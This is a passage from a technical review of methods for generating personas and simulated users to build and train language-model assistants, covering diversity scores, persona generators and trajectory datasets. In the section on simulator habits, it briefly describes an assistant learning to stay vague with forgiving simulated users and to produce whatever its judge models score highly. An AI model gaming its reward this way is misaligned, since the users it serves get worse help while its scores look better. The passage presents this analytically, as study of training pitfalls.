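| All unrelated | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4 |

The second and third collections each contain two kinds of document, but the second scores lower because one kind dominates. Rare cases barely affect the score for the same reason. If 999 of 1,000 documents are identical and the last is unrelated to them, the score is about 1.008. Deleting the last document would lower the score only to 1, even though that document might be the most useful for a test. Rare cases also matter in training, since models trained on other models' output can lose them over several generations.

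The score also doesn't measure quality. A collection of random sentences could score very well, so Friedman and Dieng advise combining the score with a quality measure. The score depends heavily on the similarity function too. Researchers usually calculate similarity from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model produces for each text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Some embedding models instead give similar numbers to texts with similar writing styles, and Su and colleagues confirmed that these models cannot measure diversity of meaning.

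Su and colleagues tested 21 scores based on embeddings. They built series of five datasets, each with 10,000 items, in which only one of variety, balance or disparity increased, and checked whether each score put the five in the right order. Several scores did this almost perfectly with artificial points in space, but none did so for all three components with sentences from Wikipedia. On the sentences, a score called Graph Entropy had the highest average rank correlation with the correct order, 0.88 (1 is perfect), and the Vendi score reached 0.77. The popular mean pairwise distance, which is the average difference between all pairs of items, did about half as well on the sentences as on the artificial points, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. The results varied with the embedding model. The text tests used single sentences, so the results may not hold for whole conversations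 or reports.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models repeat themselves when a request has many good answers. They collected 26,070 such requests from real conversations with ChatGPT and had more than 70 models answer 100 of them, 50 times each, at settings that allow random variation. For each model and request, they calculated the average embedding similarity between the 50 answers.

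This average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases for the 25 models reported in detail. The average similarity between different models was also high, at 0.71 to 0.82 for each pair. Two versions of Qwen produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." A developer who uses several models to play different customers may therefore get less variety than expected.

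Models do repeat themselves, but a similarity of 0.8 does not prove that two answers contain the same idea. Answers to different requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but two answers to the same request share a subject and often a length and format, even if their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) obtained the original answers from 43 of the models and looked for same-request pairs with different ideas, such as one answer that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. Depending on how they identified the ideas, the median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 or 0.72, and 20% or 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61.2% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, about two to three times that share.

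The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two groups in a chart of the answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers from the 43 models and weaving in 3.3%. Many other comparisons appeared a few times each. These results contradict the description of two groups but show an even stronger concentration on one idea.

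Neither study compares the models' answers with people's, although people have also likened time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. It is therefore still unknown how much less varied the models' answers to these requests are than people's.

A persona can make answers look far more varied in an embedding-based score without clearly adding ideas. In another test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried different prompts with 15 newer models and 12 topics. One prompt began by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, in effect a very short persona. This prompt raised the effective rank of the answers, a measure closely related to the Vendi score, from 43.7 to 120.2. The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about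 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and about twice as many answers could not be classified.

### Why one model's personas resemble each other

A persona changes the prompt, but the same model still writes every character's words. Companies train these models to give answers that people prefer, often using a *reward model*, which learns to predict people's ratings. Training on human feedback produced less varied output than fine-tuning on examples in a 2024 study by Robert Kirk and colleagues, cited by Schaeffer and colleagues.

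Training with a reward model may reduce the variety of a model's answers. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating less closely when the answers were of similar quality. If people like two answers equally but the reward model scores one higher, training makes that answer more likely and the other less likely. Over many requests, this could remove answers that nobody disliked. The researchers did not test whether training has this effect, and they leave open why different models resemble each other. Shared training data is another possible cause.

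Politeness is one habit that persists across personas. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) simulated drivers after a crash in which a distracted driver had badly damaged their car. When the personas were created with standard methods, the drivers were still polite and cooperative.

Conversation can narrow the output further. Each agent reads what the others have said before it replies, so an early suggestion becomes part of everyone's prompt. Salem and colleagues found that agents in TinyTroupe brainstorming sessions often settled on a few ideas, even though their instructions required every idea to be completely different from the others.

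### TinyTroupe's brainstorming experiments

To counter this, Salem and colleagues used one of TinyTroupe's "interventions". Once an agent had taken at least seven actions, a language model checked whether the agent was still proposing new ideas. If not, the program gave the agent the thought that it needed to propose something completely different. Some experiments also used action correction, in which TinyTroupe rejects actions that do not fit the agent's persona.

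The table shows the average results without and with these measures. A language model scored everything on a scale from 0 to 9, except the number of ideas. "Divergence" means that the agents discuss a growing range of topics.

| Measure | Average customers, new-idea prompts and action correction | Difficult customers, new-idea prompts and action correction | Difficult customers, new-idea prompts only |
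|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 3.85 → 8.28 | 4.17 → 2.45 | 3.96 → 9.29 |
| Divergence | 6.63 → 6.15 | 6.29 → 4.88 | 5.88 → 6.42 |
| Persona adherence | 6.72 → 5.81 | 4.15 → 4.95 | 5.34 → 4.74 |
| Self-consistency | 7.16 → 5.00 | 5.60 → 3.54 | 5.47 → 4.55 |
| Fluency | 7.27 → 6.75 | 6.34 → 3.22 | 6.45 → 6.11 |

The last column gives the clearest evidence about the prompts, because only the prompts changed there. The number of ideas more than doubled, but the agents kept less closely to their personas and contradicted themselves more. The rise in divergence was small enough to be due to chance. Salem and colleagues explain that agents can produce new ideas at a steady rate without widening the range of topics, as when they propose nine ideas that are all for meal kits.

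Adding action correction for difficult customers improved persona adherence but reduced the number of ideas to below its original level. Perhaps a difficult customer who stays in character contributes little to a brainstorming session, but that would not fully explain why the same two measures doubled the number of ideas among average customers (first column). The discussion of the results groups the experiment on average customers with the one that used only the prompts, so it is unclear how much action correction contributed to the increase.

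Each experiment used 40 groups of average customers and 24 groups of difficult ones. Salem and colleagues did not compare the model's scores with human scores, so a two-point fall in self-consistency may not match what a reader would notice. Models newer than GPT-4o-mini may handle the trade-off better. The trade-off matters for generated documents because a consultant who suddenly changes opinion to produce a new idea leaves a contradictory record.

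### Asking for several answers at once

Another approach is to ask for a list. *Verbalized Sampling* (2026) asks a model for several answers and an estimated probability for each, and Schaeffer and colleagues cite it as evidence that prompts can raise measured diversity. A model asked for one reason for a support call may give a forgotten password every time. If it is asked for five, it must also give less common reasons, and a program can then pick one at random.

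The probabilities a model gives for customers' reasons for calling are part of the text it generates. They may differ both from how often the model would give each reason and from how often real customers call for it. A developer can use them to find unlikely cases, but needs real records to set the proportions in a realistic dataset.

### Personas from the web and from population statistics

Large persona collections, such as Persona Hub from 2024, are meant to give the model a different starting point for each item. Persona Hub's billion personas come from web data, according to *Polypersona* (2025), a project on simulated survey answers that builds on them. Far fewer are public, with 200,000 in the main release, according to *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), which presents a competing collection.

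The number of personas is a poor measure of how varied the resulting text is. In most such collections, a persona is only one or two sentences long, according to *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026). A description like this may change the subject of a message but not the model's usual way of writing. Web data also over-represents people who write or appear on the web. For software testing, a few personas with relevant habits can be enough, as with the nine in PersonaTester.

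Nvidia's Nemotron-Personas instead follows population statistics, and its US collection contains one million fictional people. This makes it less likely that, say, half of the simulated customers are young software engineers. But a realistic mix of ages and occupations does not guarantee a realistic mix of behaviour, because the same model still generates each person's actions.

### Choosing attributes before the model writes

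A language model that invents a whole person at once also decides which characteristics go together. In *Tag-First*, Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez (2025) take this decision away from the model:

1. The user lists attributes and their probabilities in a configuration file, such as an 80% chance of one racial category and a 20% chance of two.
2. Ordinary code draws a set of "tags" for each person. One example is a 22-year-old conservative research assistant who was born in Spain, studied psychology and enjoys sailing.
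3. A language model looks for contradictions, such as a conflict between age and occupation, and the program discards any persona with a problem.
4. A language model writes a description from the remaining tags.
5. Another check discards the description if fewer than 90% of the tags are stated or clearly implied.

With this method, the configuration sets how likely a nurse is to be a man. However, the third step can bring back some of the model's assumptions, because the model may reject a combination that is unusual but real.

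The wording of the descriptions also retains some bias. Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues generated 1,000 personas and compared the adjectives in the descriptions of men and women. "Dynamic" made up 4.60% of the counted adjectives for women and 2.54% for men, while "resilient" made up 1.71% for women and 0.76% for men. The researchers did not generate a comparable set without the tags, so the experiment does not show how much bias the method removes.

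Drawing each attribute separately ignores the relationships between real characteristics. Income, for example, depends partly on age and occupation. *MatrAIx* (2026), a collection of 8.3 billion persona records, specifies dependencies between attributes and rules about which values are compatible. Doan and colleagues instead drew occupations independently of region, because in their first attempts the model had made too many Swiss people watchmakers or software engineers. This avoids the stereotype but also removes any real difference between regional job markets. The better choice depends on whether the data should represent a population or contain as many combinations as possible.

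### Generators that aim for coverage

Paglieri and colleagues argue that matching a population is the wrong aim for stress tests, because rare users often cause the serious failures and make up only a small share of a representative sample. They aim for coverage instead, meaning that the personas should span the whole range of possible attitudes. Their method searches for a program that can create such a group for any situation:

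1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes questionnaires about different subjects. Each measures two or three characteristics on which people can differ.
2. A candidate program creates 25 personas for a questionnaire. It first decides where each persona stands on these characteristics, then has a smaller model, Gemma 3, write the full description.
3. Gemma 3 also answers the questions as each persona.
4. Six measures show how widely the answers are spread. They include the average distance between personas and the size of the largest gap.
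5. Gemini 2.5 Pro changes the program's code, and the search keeps the versions that do best.

After 500 rounds, most of the best programs used a mathematical procedure, rather than the model, to spread the personas evenly over the characteristics. Like *Tag-First*, they therefore made the main decisions about variety before the model wrote a description.

Paglieri and colleagues then compared the answers of 100 personas from each method with those of 1,000 real people on a standard personality questionnaire that the search had not used. They also had groups of 25 personas react to two imaginary products: PlateMate, a meal-delivery service, and MoveMate, an assistant for people moving to London. A language model listed the problems the personas raised, and the researchers pooled the lists from all the methods.

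| Personas | Share of human answers covered | Share of PlateMate problems found | Share of MoveMate problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program found by the search | 62.9% | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| Program rewritten once by Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.1% | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| Nemotron-Personas | 51.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Life histories (Concordia) | 44.0% | 61.7% | 68.9% |
| Name only | 28.1% | 15.7% | 46.9% |

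The search achieved its coverage with mostly plausible personas. Of these, 98% gave answers within the range of the human ones, and three judge models rated between 93.0% and 99.2% of a larger sample as realistic. Useful findings included a visa schedule that clashed with school enrolment and older customers who needed to order meals by landline. But real people who were not in the reference data covered 91.1% of the human range, much more than even this method did.

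The advantage over the single rewrite by Claude was modest in the product tests and within the margin of error for PlateMate. The comparison with Nemotron-Personas is partly unfair because its personas represent the United States, while MoveMate is set in Britain. The personality data also comes from an online project rather than a representative American sample, so it cannot show how well Nemotron-Personas matches its intended population. The percentages for problems are out of all the problems that the simulated users found, and real customers might raise others.

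A developer whose personas cover the whole range of people can later select more of the common kinds to imitate a real population. This requires knowing how common each kind is.

### When model-written detail skews the population

Long descriptions may seem the obvious way to make simulated people more individual. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, found that they can have the opposite effect on how the people vote. They compared four kinds of persona, each with more model-written content than the one before:

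- The basic personas contain only age, sex, race and state. The researchers drew these from US census data on how the characteristics occur together, without a language model.
- A model then adds facts such as income and occupation, mostly from fixed categories.
- Next, it adds subjective details such as political affiliation and leisure interests.
- In the freest version, it writes a whole description from the basic characteristics.

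The researchers created about a million personas with six open models, sampling 1,000 people per state for each kind of persona, and had models choose each persona's answer to a question. In simulations of the 2024 presidential election with Llama 3.1, the basic personas came closest to the real result. Each addition to the personas moved the vote further left, until the Democratic candidate won every state. The same drift occurred in simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections, even though the results were probably in the models' training data. It also occurred when one model wrote the personas and another chose their votes.

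More detailed personas also tended to choose an expensive but environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no answers from real people to compare these with, so the results show only that the added details changed the choices. For the elections, they had real results and put the basic personas through the same voting procedure, so the loss of accuracy comes from the added text, not just from the way the models simulate voting. The descriptions also became more positive in tone as the model wrote more of them.

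This complicates Salem and colleagues' advice to make persona files as long as possible so that the model has less to invent during the simulation. If a model also writes the files, it just invents the details earlier, though a developer can inspect or change them before the simulation starts.

Detail can also improve accuracy. *DeepPersona* (2025) reports that its detailed personas came 17% closer to real personality data than people simulated by a language model in the ordinary way. However, a method can improve accuracy on personality scores while distorting votes, or the reverse. *Synthia* (2025) instead bases personas on real social media posts, partly to reduce demographic bias. The details then come from outside the model, but only from people who post. Developers can test the effect of detail by running the same simulation with short and long personas and comparing both with any available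 real figures.

### PersonaFactory's writing styles

Doan and colleagues start from existing conversations so that the model has less to invent. *PersonaFactory* contains 743,010 personas, which three models wrote from a list of 177 countries and 575 occupations. Each persona has a background layer, which includes age, occupation and native language, and a style layer, which describes how the person types, including punctuation, spelling mistakes, emoji and switches between languages.

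A program matches a persona to an existing conversation, and a model rewrites the user's messages in the persona's style. The request should stay the same. The program protects numbers, quotations and code from changes, and leaves messages alone if their exact wording matters. A model then writes new assistant replies. The result is about 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages.

A judge model rated 96.6% of the conversations as preserving the user's intent and 67.1% as adopting the intended style. Under a stricter test, about three quarters of the user's messages kept exactly the same request. The models almost always followed instructions about emoji. They wrote longer messages when imitating people who write at length, but hardly shortened them when imitating people who write briefly. Simulated customers on τ-bench had the same fault.

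The method varies how people write, but the range of requests still depends on the original conversations, some of which are real chats with ChatGPT and others synthetic. For example, if nobody in the originals asks about a lost parcel, the 743,010 writing styles will not add that request.

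## Training models on simulated conversations

Developers can train an assistant on simulated conversations in two ways. In *imitation*, they save conversations in which one model (the *teacher*) handled a request well, then fine-tune another (the *student*) to write the same replies. The record of each conversation, called a *trajectory*, contains the user's messages, the assistant's replies and any tool calls. In *reinforcement learning*, the assistant talks to a live simulated user and receives a score for the conversation. Training then makes the replies that led to high scores more likely.

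Suppose h_t is everything that comes before the assistant's turn t, and a_t is what the teacher wrote at that point. Imitation adjusts the student π to increase

Σ_t log π(a_t | h_t),

so that the teacher's words become more probable. Reinforcement learning increases the average score

E[R(u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …)],

where the student writes each reply a_t, the simulated user writes each message u_t, and R is the score. A student that imitates never sees the consequences of its own mistakes during training. A student in reinforcement learning does see them, but only through the reactions of the simulated user.

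### MATRIX and its simulated society

CAMEL's role-played conversations between pairs of agents were an early source of data for models to imitate. In *Synthesizing Post-Training Data for LLMs through Multi-Agent Simulation*, Tang, Pang and colleagues (2024) replaced the pairs with a society of 1,000 agents called MATRIX. They based the agents on real profiles from the social network X and had a language model remove private information. The model also gave each agent life goals and a plan. For example, a medical professor who wants to spread scientific knowledge plans to do research, publish papers and give lectures.

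A program sorted the agents into 200 groups of one to ten people with similar profiles. In each group, a language model called the "modulator" selected which members would be told of an action and whether to pass it on to other groups. Once every agent in a group had acted, the record of their actions formed one scenario.

The researchers had a model turn each agent's situation into a question for an assistant and write the answer, then trained on these pairs rather than on the interactions themselves. In one scenario, an IT manager takes a data science course and analyses data about cars. The resulting question is how to adjust two settings of a model that predicts fuel economy from engine size and weight.

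Tang and colleagues compared the method with 20 others on 12 benchmarks. For their main result, they trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on 20,000 question-and-answer pairs and tested it on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a language model judges answers to general requests. It scored higher on both than Meta's own assistant version of the model, which Meta had trained on more than 10 million pairs.

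Comparing 20,000 pairs with 10 million exaggerates the saving in data, because the model that wrote the questions and answers was already a trained assistant, and the student benefited indirectly from that model's training data. A preliminary experiment showed that questions based on a user's situation made better training data than questions without one. This supports using scenarios, but a model could also invent them without 1,000 interacting agents.

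### One trajectory from draft to dataset

A program can check whether an airline's database contains the right booking much more easily than whether advice about a prediction model is good. *APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Salesforce project, therefore sets the correct result for each task before simulating the conversation. It generates new tasks for the shop and the airline from τ-bench, using the same tools and company rules.

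The first phase produces a task with a checkable answer:

1. A program selects tools that can follow one another, such as one that finds an order and one that changes it. It adds company rules, sample data and a persona from Persona Hub.
2. A language model drafts the customer's request, the actions that would fulfil it, and any information the customer should receive.
3. Code carries out the actions in a copy of the database, records what changes, and tests the actions against the company's rules.
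4. A committee of language models compares the request with the recorded changes and votes on whether they match.
5. If the draft fails, a model summarises the reasons and the author model tries again, up to three times for the shop and five for the airline.

This feedback raised the share of successful tasks from 28% to 70%.

In the second phase, one model plays the customer and GPT-4o plays the assistant. The customer model receives the request and the persona, but not the correct actions, and reveals the details gradually. Code then compares the final database and the assistant's answers with the correct result, as in τ-bench. Each task gets up to three attempts, and the researchers keep only the successful conversations. The success rate was 67%.

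A task from a later project, *WRIT* (Gu, Han and Zhou, 2026), shows how the final comparison works. A customer of the same kind of airline wants to fly one way from Newark to Houston on 25 May in business class, and she asks for the direct flight that leaves at 8:00 and arrives at 11:30. The correct action is to book her on flight HAT188. If the assistant looks up the flights and books HAT188, the database matches and the conversation becomes training data. If it books a later direct flight instead, the program discards the conversation because the flight number in the database is wrong, even if the customer thanks the assistant and the transcript reads just as well.

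Some tasks fail a check before any conversation takes place. Prabhakar and colleagues create longer tasks by joining shorter ones that belong to the same persona. For example, one short task might return an order and another might cancel the same order. Each is valid alone, but together they break the company's rules, so the check of the combined actions rejects the longer task.

The researchers published 5,000 trajectories, averaging seven tool calls and six user messages each. They trained models of several sizes on this and other tool-use data. Their 70-billion-parameter model completed 56.2% of τ-bench's tasks, compared with 38.2% for Llama 3.1 70B and 52.9% for GPT-4o. The student model probably did better than its teacher partly because the researchers had removed the teacher's failures. The result is weak evidence of how the model would perform for other companies, because the test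 used the same shop, airline, tools and rules as the training data. A language model also played the customers in the test.

Prabhakar and colleagues also made the simulated customer more consistent. The customer model writes four candidate messages, and a scoring step picks the one that best fits the task. When they used this customer to test GPT-4o on the retail tasks, the variance between five runs fell from 11.1 to 2.6, and the average success rate rose from 62.8% to 67.0%. However, the scoring instructions give lower marks to unhelpful messages such as "I don't remember", which real customers send. Part of the increase in success rate may therefore come from the simulated customer being easier to help.

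### Real tools and longer searches

APIGen-MT's tasks use only 28 tools. In *TOUCAN*, Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025) generated 1.5 million trajectories using more than 2,000 real tools. The tools came from servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to outside services. Of about 2,800 servers, they kept 495 that worked without a password or special set-up. Five models wrote the tasks, and three of these also played the assistant.

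Real services return different answers over time, so there is no stored final state to compare with. The filter instead checks that the tools returned no errors, and a program checks whether the assistant used the required tools in the expected order. A judge model then rates whether the assistant fulfilled the request without unnecessary steps. An assistant that calls the right tools but misreads their answers could pass if the judge makes the same mistake.

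Most of these trajectories contain a single request. For the rest, the researchers split complex tasks into a series of questions or had a model write follow-up questions. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on increasingly large mixtures to measure the effect of each kind of data. BFCL tests whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments.

| Training data | BFCL | τ-bench, airline | τ-bench, retail |
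|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 17.3% | 44.5% |
| Single requests | 60.2% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| Plus requests that the available tools cannot fulfil | 64.7% | 16.8% | 41.6% |
| Plus variations with personas and extra constraints | 64.6% | 17.3% | 43.7% |
| Plus conversations with several turns | 65.1% | 22.0% | 48.5% |

Training on single requests made the model better at calling functions but worse at serving customers. Only the mixture that included longer conversations outperformed the original model on τ-bench. Each mixture was larger than the one before, so some of the later gains may come from the amount of data. None of the three model sizes improved on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, and the smallest model's score fell from 16.7% to 10.5%.

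Gu and colleagues looked at why some short conversations are still difficult. In a harder version of the Houston booking, the customer accepts either of two dates and either of two New York airports, and wants the fastest flight. The correct booking is still HAT188, but the assistant needs nine lookups to find it instead of two. Other methods mostly make tasks harder by adding more database changes, so the student gets little practice comparing options before it acts.

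WRIT includes both kinds of task. It also gives the simulated customers scripts for their behaviour, such as naming the wrong date at first or claiming that another employee has already approved a refund. The scripts change how the customer talks but leave the correct result the same. Gu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on 2,000 trajectories from each of five datasets, then tested it on the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench:

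| Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| APIGen-MT | 40.9% |
| Simia | 46.8% |
| CoVe | 52.9% |
| AReaL | 55.6% |
| WRIT | 68.0% |

GPT-5.1 completed 62.8% of the same tasks with its reasoning mode switched off. The comparison of datasets does not separate the effect of the task design from that of the ability of the model that played the assistant, which in APIGen-MT was GPT-4o. Removing parts of WRIT gives better evidence about the design. Without the tasks that need many lookups, success on the most lookup-intensive airline tasks fell from 57.5% to 41.3%, although there were only 20 of these. Without the scripts, success across all airline tasks fell from 61.0% to 49.5%. As with APIGen-MT, the test used simulated customers and the same company as the training data.

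### PersonaForge's 16,000 real sessions

Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) began *PersonaForge* by analysing 16,000 real sessions between people and AI agents, half from public datasets and half from an assistant they had deployed internally. In 75.9% of the sessions, the user sent more than one message. These longer sessions had a median of 10 user messages and an average of 99 tool calls, and users corrected the assistant in 38.7% of them. The correction figure is rough because it comes from a search for words such as "wrong", "error" and "fix" in follow-up messages. A programmer who asks the assistant to fix an old error would count as correcting it.

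To create a simulated user, the researchers start from a real opening message in a public collection of chats. A language model generates a description of a person who might have sent it and invents the surrounding situation. It also writes "connected memories", which are facts the user knows but has not yet mentioned. The simulated user then sends a running agent short messages that add requirements or point out mistakes. After filtering, the dataset contained about 6,300 conversations, averaging 9.3 user messages each.

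Lv and colleagues fine-tuned two models and tested them on 138 tasks designed around features of the training data, such as requests that emerge gradually. Claude Opus 4.6 played the users and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the results. The average score rose from 76.2% to 80.3% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 60.4% to 76.1% for MiMo-V2-Flash. On tasks from a separate benchmark, Qwen3.5-27B gained only 1.4 points, while MiMo-V2-Flash still gained 10.1.

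They also trained Qwen3.5-27B on the same amount of data made by replaying real users' messages. The model scored 75.6%, slightly less than without extra training. A replayed user cannot react to a new reply. For example, the message "No, the other file" only makes sense if the assistant has just opened the wrong one. This gives live simulation an advantage over a fixed script, even if a person wrote the script. But the test users were also simulated, so the comparison does not show which kind of training would work better for real people.

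### The simulated inboxes behind Muse Glimmer

An assistant that manages someone's email needs more background than a customer-service agent does. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Muse Glimmer team, Meta, 2026) describes how the team created this background for an open model that runs on a personal computer. Each simulated world, called a "universe", consists of a persona with 10 to 14 contacts and several weeks of email, calendar entries, documents and chat messages.

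A program fills the apps in a fixed order so that later content can refer to earlier content. For example, it creates contacts before the emails that mention them. The simulated tools accept the same commands as the real ones and return answers in the same format. If the assistant sends a message to a contact named Alice, a language model writes her reply based on her profile.

A model creates the tasks last, by reading a summary of the universe and proposing goals that the universe's apps and contacts make possible. It then rewrites the goals as natural requests, adds any missing emails or invitations, and lists criteria for judging the assistant's work.

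The same worlds also supply training examples about privacy. The teacher, Meta's larger model Muse Spark, receives instructions about what information is appropriate to share with whom. The team discards a trajectory if the teacher reveals too much, leaves out something necessary or fails to finish the task. They then delete the instructions from the saved record, so that the student learns to behave this way without them. Later, reinforcement learning penalises oversharing and rewards sharing necessary information correctly.

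On a privacy test called CIMemories, Muse Glimmer shared information inappropriately in 26.4% of cases, compared with 12.1% for Gemma4-31B and 53.4% for Qwen3.6-27B. It also shared more of the necessary information than Gemma (64.8% against 53.0%). Muse Glimmer's abilities also come from Muse Spark's other outputs and from reinforcement learning, so these scores do not measure how much the simulated inboxes contributed.

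### What filtering removes and what it leaves

Checking the final database removes conversations with the wrong result, but not poor steps on the way to the right one. In a successful conversation, the assistant may have tried a nonexistent order number, apologised and then found the correct one. APIGen-MT trains on every assistant reply in such a conversation, so the student model also learns the failed attempt. Meta's team handles this by *masking*, which keeps bad tool calls and bad searches in the record as context but does not train the model to produce them.

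Filtering can also change the mix of users. Suppose a simulation produces equal numbers of clear and vague customers, and the teacher succeeds with 80% of the clear ones and 40% of the vague ones. Two thirds of the saved conversations will involve clear customers, so students get less practice with the customers the teacher found more difficult. Repeated attempts help keep difficult tasks in the dataset. With three independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.2³ = 99% for a clear customer and 1 − 0.6³ = 78% for a vague one.

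Some filters check the simulated user instead of the result. Lv and colleagues look for role reversal, in which the user starts doing the assistant's work. Their program flags user messages longer than 1,500 characters, because 99.2% of real follow-up messages are shorter. This catches a user who suddenly writes the whole report, but it misses one who is too patient or too well organised, because that user's messages are of normal length. Filtering also cannot add a kind of customer that the simulation never produced.

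Prabhakar and colleagues discard failed conversations but suggest that future work could use them as examples of what not to do. Dashore, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Customization and Deployment of Multi-Agent Systems for Enterprise Applications*, use weaker replies in a similar way to train a car-sales chatbot at the bank Capital One. A stronger model rewrites the teacher model's replies in simulated customer conversations. The student model first learns to imitate the rewritten replies, then trains on pairs that mark the rewritten reply as better than the original.

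The student has about 10 billion parameters and its teacher has 70 billion. After both steps, the student passed all 120 scenarios in a test of complete conversations and did better than the teacher at planning and understanding requests. The second step was necessary to reach this level. The researchers also tested the system's individual parts on 1,424 conversations, in which the customers were also simulated.

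### When an assistant learns the simulator's habits

None of the gains described so far were measured in conversations with real people. The tests on τ-bench and τ²-bench, and those by PersonaForge and Capital One, used simulated users. Tests such as BFCL use prepared requests, and AlpacaEval 2 uses a model to judge the answers. An assistant could improve on all of these by getting better specifically at dealing with simulated users.

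This risk is greatest in reinforcement learning, because the simulated user determines which situations the assistant practises. The user's next message is drawn from a distribution P(u_{t+1} | o_t, a_t), where o_t is the conversation up to the user's latest message and a_t is the assistant's reply, and this distribution differs between real people and simulated users. Suppose a simulated user always responds to a vague answer by politely restating the whole request, while a real person might leave or repeat the same three words. The assistant then loses little in training by being vague, since it gets a second chance with better information.

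Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this risk by training copies of one assistant with different simulated users. The assistant was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model. All the simulated users in the main comparison were based on a larger version, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

- For plain role-play, a prompt tells the model to act as a user with a certain aim.
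- For role-play with a real opening, the first message comes from a real chat and the model writes the rest.
- For role-play with a persona, the prompt adds a way of behaving, such as impatience.
- For the fine-tuned user, the researchers trained the model on real users' messages from WildChat, as Naous and colleagues had done for UserLM-8b.

The users' aims also came from WildChat, where a model had summarised what each person wanted. Only the simulated user received the aim, so the assistant had to infer it from the messages. After at most five exchanges, two judge models scored the conversation from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores was the assistant's reward. The training method and the judges were the same in every case.

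The first test, WildBench, contains 1,024 real conversations that were not part of the training data. The assistant writes the next reply, and three different judge models compare it with a checklist of about 11 items. In the second test, each trained assistant talked to several of the simulated users. One of these was new to all the assistants. The researchers had fine-tuned it on later WildChat conversations, in which people had used other AI models. The scores from the second test are on a scale of 0 to 100:

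| Simulated user in training | WildBench items satisfied | Score with plain role-play | Score with the fine-tuned user | Score with the new user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Plain role-play | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-play with a real opening | 56.6% | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Role-play with a persona | 57.7% | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

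All four trained assistants seem about equally good when the partner is plain role-play, and their differences appear only with the other partners. Training with plain role-play raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that partner but by only 12 with the fine-tuned users. A developer who tested the assistant only with its training partner would have missed the smaller gain.

The 12 points may still overstate the improvement, because the scores come from the same judges that provided the rewards. An assistant can learn to produce what those judges score highly, which would raise its score with any partner.

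#### The test with 283 people

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 participants through Prolific. Each one worked on a blog post, a creative text or a personal statement, on a topic they chose from a list. Two anonymous assistants answered side by side for at least five turns. The participant picked the better reply each time, and the conversation continued from there. With ties taken into account, the results were:

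| Comparison | Share won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the fine-tuned user vs original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user vs trained with plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |
| Trained with plain role-play vs original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |

People had no measurable preference for the assistant trained with plain role-play over the original, even though it had gained 20 points in simulation. They moderately preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulated user, but the original still won about two in five comparisons. Participants often described the preferred assistant as more personal and more aware of the context, though some found its responses too long when they wanted a brief text.

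The choice of simulated user mattered most for open-ended tasks. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user satisfied 12.9 percentage points more of the items in creative writing than the one trained with plain role-play, and 10.2 more in editing. The two assistants did not differ significantly in maths or programming, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

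Using a larger model to simulate the user helped more when the model was fine-tuned on real messages than when it only played a persona. When Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the persona-based user with the newer and larger Qwen3-32B, the share of items satisfied rose only from 57.7% to 59.2%, which could be due to chance. With fine-tuned users, the share rose from 60.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model to 64.8% for a 32-billion-parameter one. A larger model can learn more from real messages, but one that only plays a persona may write more fluently without behaving more like a person.

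WildBench and the fine-tuned user both come from WildChat, so the benchmark may favour that user. The study with people avoids this problem, but it covered only writing tasks and the plainest form of role-play. The evidence that personas are less effective than fine-tuning therefore comes entirely from automatic tests. In the study with people, both assistants also continued from the reply the participant preferred, so neither had to recover from its own weaker replies. The gap between them might differ if each had its own conversation.

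The trained assistants were small and had no tools, so the results may not apply to larger models or to tasks such as booking flights. For customer service, the best evidence from live participants is still the gain that Chopra and colleagues measured. Their training partly used evolved personas rather than a fine-tuned simulated user.

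## Training models on generated documents

When a model learns to imitate conversations, only the assistant's replies usually count as training material. A model that trains on documents learns to predict the whole text. For a document made up of N *tokens* (words or pieces of words), x₁ to x_N, training reduces the *loss*

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

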